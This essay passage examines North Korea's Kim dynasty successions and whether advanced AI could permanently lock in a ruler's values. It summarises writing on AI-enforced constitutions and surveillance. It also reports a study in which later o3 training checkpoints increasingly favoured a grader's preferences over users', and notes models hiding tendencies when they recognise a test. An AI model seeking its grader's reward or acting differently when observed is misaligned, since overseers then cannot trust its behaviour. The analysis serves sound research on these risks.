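The forecasters also overlooked that a dictator's death seldom brings down his regime. *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, published by Good Authority, summarises Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor's study of all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in place a year later in 87 per cent of cases and five years later in 76 per cent. After other kinds of exit, such as coups, revolts and term limits, the figures were 43 and 32 per cent. The people around a dying dictator have usually done well under him, so they have a strong reason to agree on a replacement.

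Rulers who died in office had lasted 16 years on average, against seven for the others. Their governments were already unusually durable, so the figures above don't mean that a leader's death is good for a regime. When the leader died, 22 per cent of highly personal dictatorships collapsed, compared with 6 per cent of those with strong institutions. North Korea has features of both types.

It was therefore normal for a regime to outlive one leader, and not extraordinary for it to outlive two. If a regime had the average odds of lasting five years after each death, and the two outcomes were independent, it would survive both about 58 per cent of the time. Keeping power in the family is much rarer. Brownlee's 22 cases include only eight sons who took over, out of 258 rulers, although his definitions exclude some well-known successions, such as Haiti's. A second handover to a son must be rarer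 still, and *Saving Socialism* calls North Korea the world's only communist dynasty.

### What the title added

The title of Eternal President probably contributed little to either succession. Kim Jong-il had already been in charge for four years, through the worst of the famine, when the assembly created it in 1998. The title could have helped in 2011 by reminding officials that legitimate authority came from Kim Il-sung's family. But by then the regime had spent decades building a cult around the family through schools, monuments and compulsory portraits, and there is no way to observe how the succession would have gone with the cult but without the title. Byman and Lind mention the title in passing as one part of the cult and do not try to measure its effect. Most regimes in the 79 cases survived their leader's death, and few can have needed to keep a dead leader as president to do so.

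The cult as a whole made it clear to officials that the next leader would come from the Kim family, which reduced the uncertainty that makes successions dangerous. Officials still had to judge which member of the family to back, as the contest between Kim Jong-il and his uncle showed.

### A fourth generation

Kim Jong-un now appears to be preparing his daughter, who is reportedly named Kim Ju-ae and is about 13, to succeed him. According to ABC News' *'Like gods reigning over humans'* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, she has made dozens of public appearances since late 2022, all with her father. State media have called her his "most beloved" child, and one picture shows an elderly general kneeling before her. South Korea's spy agency considers her the likely heir. Eight of the 11 defectors interviewed by the Associated Press agreed, while the other three doubted that such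 a patriarchal country would accept a woman.

In September, La Nación's *El heredero oculto de Kim Jong Un* (2026) reported that South Korean intelligence was trying to find out whether Kim also has a son, though it still considered his daughter the most likely successor.

Presenting a child this early carries little of the usual risk that an heir will overthrow the ruler, because a 13-year-old cannot gather a faction. It also gives her time for an apprenticeship as long as Kim Jong-il's. But Kim Jong-un might die while she is too young to rule, leaving relatives and generals to compete for control of her. If Goldring and Ward are right about how the last succession worked, a sudden rise of officials from outside his inner circle would be better evidence of a settled succession plan than her appearances at parades.

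## Whether AI could preserve a leader's values for good

If Kim Jong-un's daughter succeeds him, she will be able to choose how to interpret his wishes, as he has done with those of his father and grandfather. A ruler could prevent this only if something other than an heir carried out his wishes after he died. Several writers on advanced AI think a machine could eventually do that.

### Who makes the comparison

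Formation Research, a non-profit start-up that studies the risk of lock-in, gives North Korea under the Kim family as an example of lock-in. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists Kim Il-sung among the rulers who tried to put off death. He spent public money on longevity research and received blood transfusions from young Koreans.

Other writers use other rulers as examples. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case that AI could lock in values. It mentions the pharaoh Akhenaten, who suppressed the worship of every god but one and put up monuments with names like "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". The old religion returned after his death. The paper also mentions Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted twelve years. In Forethought's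 *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines that Stalin had uploaded his mind in the 1950s or trained an AI to imitate him closely.

The economist Bryan Caplan worried about succession before any of them. In a 2005 Econlib preview of his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", he pointed out that the Soviet Union and China both became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. He argued that a totalitarian state needs reliable successors to last, but that while freer countries exist, it must either expose its future leaders to demoralising outside influences or fall dangerously behind. So he feared any technology that solved the succession problem, and any movement toward world government.

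North Korea is hard to square with Caplan's argument, because it has had two successions with a rich democracy next door and neither heir relaxed one-man rule. Readers raised the case in a later Econlib discussion, *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, and one suggested that a family dynasty can select heirs as brutal as the founder. Caplan replied that inheritance selects for ruthlessness less than any other route to power, so hereditary dictators are the most likely to give up power peacefully. Kim Jong-un doesn't fit that pattern, since he had his uncle executed two years after taking over, but one family is not enough to refute a claim about dictators in general.

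### What counts as lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues call a feature of the world locked in at a particular time if an extremely well-informed observer would have been notably uncertain about its long-run outcome before then and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having a non-trivial probability. This observer is as well informed as someone who had watched millions of civilisations like ours, but still cannot predict things like the weather.

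They are most concerned with global value lock-in, a term they apply to outcomes that last at least millions of years. Before lock-in, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely ever to adopt values from outside it.

The philosopher Toby Ord had defined lock-in differently, as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. That definition excludes a regime in which some people could change everything but never will. MacAskill considers such regimes central examples of lock-in and therefore prefers the predictive definition, although he notes that it doesn't sharply distinguish lock-in from other lasting effects of early events.

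On the predictive definition, the clause of 1998 locked in very little, because any later leader could delete it.

### The argument in three steps

Finnveden and colleagues assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They argue that AGI would make lock-in feasible, but they do not claim that anyone will attempt it. To lock in its values, an institution would have to store them, act on them and prevent anyone from disrupting it.

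Storing a leader's values is the easiest part of preserving them. Writing preserves his words, but his successors cannot look up his answer to a question he never considered. An AGI trained on his values could answer it, and so could a whole-brain emulation, a hypothetical working copy of his mind on a computer. Computers can detect and correct copying errors, and an institution could keep copies in so many places that no local accident would destroy them all. North Korea preserved Kim Il-sung's words well enough, but his heirs were still free to decide what he would have wanted on nuclear weapons.

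Carrying out the values is harder, because at present a ruler can delegate only to people, who have ambitions of their own. In North Korea this job has always fallen to the leader's heir, and one heir abandoned the goal of reunification. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI could do all the work an institution needs to survive. Developers could test the systems in simulated crises, perhaps inspect their reasoning directly, and design them without the human desires for status and survival.

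Nobody yet knows how to align such a system, that is, how to make it reliably pursue the goals its designers intend. But Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires only a fairly simple version of the task, since human-level AI would be enough. A ruler with no rivals to keep up with could use slow and expensive methods. He could also accept an imperfect match, because an AI that mostly shared his values and never handed over to a successor might serve him better than a long line of heirs, each a little further from those values.

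To prevent disruption, the institution would need to watch anyone who might overthrow it. Finnveden and colleagues consider the extreme case of one loyal AI for every person. They note that in 2022, renting eight advanced chips that together probably matched the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching each of North Korea's roughly 26 million people around the clock would cost more than $2 trillion a year, about a hundred times the country's annual output around 2010. They expect the price to fall a great deal and doubt that such close surveillance would be necessary.

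This third step is where the Kims have done best without AI, as their survival of the famine showed.

### Reloading the founder

MacAskill describes how a dominant power could use these methods to make a constitution permanent:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives the AGI the means of enforcement, either by letting it run the country or by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution.
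3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that encode what a neural network has learned, in several places.
4. It reloads the original AGI from time to time to check that the working versions, which change as they learn, still have the same goals.

He compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means. North Korea has never had anything like it, because the living leader has always made the final decisions.

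If North Korea's government could have consulted an AI copy of Kim Il-sung in December 2023, before his grandson Kim Jong-un gave up reunification, someone would first have had to tell the copy about the thirty years since his death. Whoever wrote that briefing could have steered the answer. To guard against this, Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could start many copies, give each a different summary with the arguments in a different order, let some of them advise on how to brief the rest, and then compare their conclusions. That might counter a slanted briefing, but it would not help if the person who wanted a different answer also ran the procedure. Kim Jong-un would also have had no reason to consult the copy, and nobody in the country could have made him.

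MacAskill's plan deals with this by giving the AGI control of the armed forces, so that no living ruler could ignore it. But this would create a version of the crown-prince problem, because the founder would have to trust the AGI with the army while he was alive, or trust his officials to hand the army over after his death.

MacAskill imagines copies of Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army, so that nobody would be left to rebel. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that copies of a human brain could come into conflict, since people are partly selfish and each copy would pursue its own happiness. The copies of Stalin might therefore be very dangerous to one another. Partly for this reason, Finnveden and colleagues expect newly designed AI to give a ruler more control than copies of human minds would. They also expect it to arrive sooner.

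### An illustration in numbers

An invented example shows why copying could matter so much. Suppose each new heir has a 0.8 probability of keeping a certain commitment, regardless of what earlier heirs did. The probability that the commitment survives ten successions is then 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 0.11.

Now suppose that three computers store the commitment instead. In each period, every copy has a 0.01 chance of corruption, and the institution follows the majority and then repairs any faulty copy. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies fail. With *p* as the chance that one copy fails, the probability is

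3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3 × 0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.000001 ≈ 0.0003.

The commitment then survives ten periods with a probability of about 0.997. The table adds two complications to the three copies.

| Arrangement | Chance of surviving one period | Chance of surviving ten |
|---|---|---|
| Human heirs | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Three copies with independent errors | 0.9997 | 0.997 |
| Three copies, plus a 0.01 chance per period of a fault that corrupts all of them | 0.99 | 0.90 |
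| Three copies, plus a ruler with authority to rewrite them, who does so with probability 0.2 per period | 0.80 | 0.11 |

A shared fault makes failure in any one period about 35 times as likely, and adding more copies would not help. Finnveden and colleagues recognise this danger and propose spreading the copies across the world and replacing damaged ones promptly. They argue that events large enough to strike many copies at once are rare and usually noticeable. This is a good answer for disasters such as earthquakes, but it is less convincing for a flaw in the original training, which every copy would inherit.

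With a ruler who can rewrite the copies, as in North Korea, the benefit of copying disappears entirely.

The calculation also treats a commitment as either intact or corrupted. In many of North Korea's hard cases, the stored words were intact, but people had to decide how to apply them to new situations.

### Whether undying things keep their values

The economist Robin Hanson objects that something can live forever without keeping the same values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a response to MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he notes that firms, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. People also change their values within a lifetime, and software changes and decays even though it doesn't age. Hanson sees good reasons to doubt some writers' idea that an AGI would keep its values in a separate module that learning could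 not affect.

North Korea's history suggests that organisations and people both change their goals over time. The Workers' Party has outlived two leaders, but it has dropped or redefined much of what the first, Kim Il-sung, said he wanted. Kim turned from war to promises of peaceful unification, so he might have changed course again if he had lived forever.

The reply is that the people inside organisations get replaced and programmers keep altering software, whereas an institution could reset an AI to its original state as often as it liked. This answers only part of the objection, because an AI that forgot everything at each reset could not govern a changing country. Finnveden and colleagues also have doubts about AI that keeps learning. Error correction ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly, but it does not prevent goals from changing as a result of correctly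 processing new information. People seem to hold their values as a tangle of habits and intuitions, and if an AGI does too, learning could shift them. The concepts used to express a goal may also change in meaning.

It can be hard to say what counts as value drift. If a reloaded Kim Il-sung learned how far the South had pulled ahead and then gave up on reunification, he might have drifted, or he might have been protecting something he valued more, such as his family's rule. Finnveden and colleagues propose two tests. An institution could give a less-informed copy a faithful summary of the new view and ask it whether the better-informed copy has broken a rule it never wanted broken. It could also check whether copies reach different verdicts when they hear the arguments in a different order. If the answers remained unclear, a cautious institution could refuse to consider the question, or even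 halt all progress in philosophy and technology.

Finnveden and colleagues regard storage and protection from disruption as well established, and the stability of AI goals as somewhat less certain. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are especially confident that a society on Earth could stay stable for millions of years, because it could simply stagnate.

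### Whether a longer life would be enough

A dictator might prefer to live forever. In *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, Wiblin and Harris (2018) report Caplan's estimate that Stalin would have an 80 per cent chance of still ruling Russia today if his life-extension programme had worked. In the same interview Wiblin asked Sandberg, who studied catastrophic risks at Oxford, whether North Korea's prospects would be much worse if Kim Jong-un could live indefinitely.

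Sandberg used a database of political leaders to estimate how age affects a ruler's chance of losing power at any given time, and then removed that effect. Without it, the average authoritarian ruler, who lasts about 12 years, would gain only four more. Few dictators stay in power long enough for old age to matter, because most lose power to the people around them.

This is good evidence that longer lives alone would change little for the typical dictator. But the Kims are far from typical. Kim Il-sung ruled for 46 years and Kim Jong-il for 17, and both died in office of natural causes. For rulers that secure, ageing may be the main remaining threat, so an average for all dictators probably understates how much a cure would help them. Sandberg also assumes that the dictator has ambitious colleagues, whereas under the AI proposals loyal machines would replace them, so we can infer little from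 his estimate about a state run by AI.

### Rivals abroad

Even a perfectly loyal AI could lose a war. Finnveden and colleagues' conclusion about lock-in lasting millions of years applies to an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, which North Korea has never come close to having. An isolated state also cannot safely choose to stagnate while its neighbours develop new weapons.

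MacAskill thinks lock-in could begin on a smaller scale. A single country could put AI in charge of enforcing its constitution, and the arrangement might last indefinitely if the country later came to dominate the world or kept a stable share of power, which could happen if future technology made defence much easier than attack. A ruler could start without the full system. If he secured ten years in power, he might use them to secure another twenty, and those to secure forty, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Kim Jong-il's long apprenticeship worked in a similar way, but the family had to start again with the next heir.

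80,000 Hours notes that a regime could buy, copy or steal the technology instead of inventing it. A poor country would most likely do this, and would then depend on foreign chips or on software whose makers might have designed it to serve their own interests.

The same profile roughly estimates the risk over the next century at 0.3 per cent. This is the product of a 25 per cent chance that technology will make permanent entrenchment possible, a 25 per cent chance that someone then tries it, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds against rivals. The last figure is the lowest partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist. Caplan's estimate is higher, a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Most of the gap comes from the longer period, since 0.3 per cent per century adds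 up to about 3 per cent over ten centuries. All these numbers are guesses. Caplan wrote on Econlib (2008) that, of all the dangers in the book containing his chapter, only nuclear war gave him pause.

### What training does to a model's goals

The case for AI guardians depends on whether developers can give a system a goal and keep it there. Recent evidence is discouraging about whether they can give current models the goal they intend. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues from the testing organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. They wanted to know whether a model trained this way learns to do what its users want or what it believes the grader rewards.

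It is hard to tell whether a model is trying to please its grader or its users. If researchers convince a model that the grader prefers one style of computer code, and it starts writing in that style, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like the style too. To separate these explanations, Højmark and colleagues further trained models on invented documents that stated as fact that the grader preferred one thing and the users or developers another. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. The later versions followed the grader's stated preference more often.

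A dictator's engineers would face the same problem. They might try to train an AI guardian to serve the founder's values and end up with one that served whoever graded it, much as North Korean officials learned to satisfy the living leader when they invoked the dead one. But the method could also help them. Finnveden and colleagues had suggested testing an AI's loyalty by altering its beliefs, for instance by making it believe nobody was testing it. Højmark and colleagues think their technique could measure many tendencies that models might hide when they recognise a test.

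The experiment provides less evidence about whether a goal would last once a model had it. If nobody changes a model's weights, the goals they encode stay the same. The o3 versions differed because training continued between them, and a guardian that had to govern for centuries would probably need to keep learning in a similar way.
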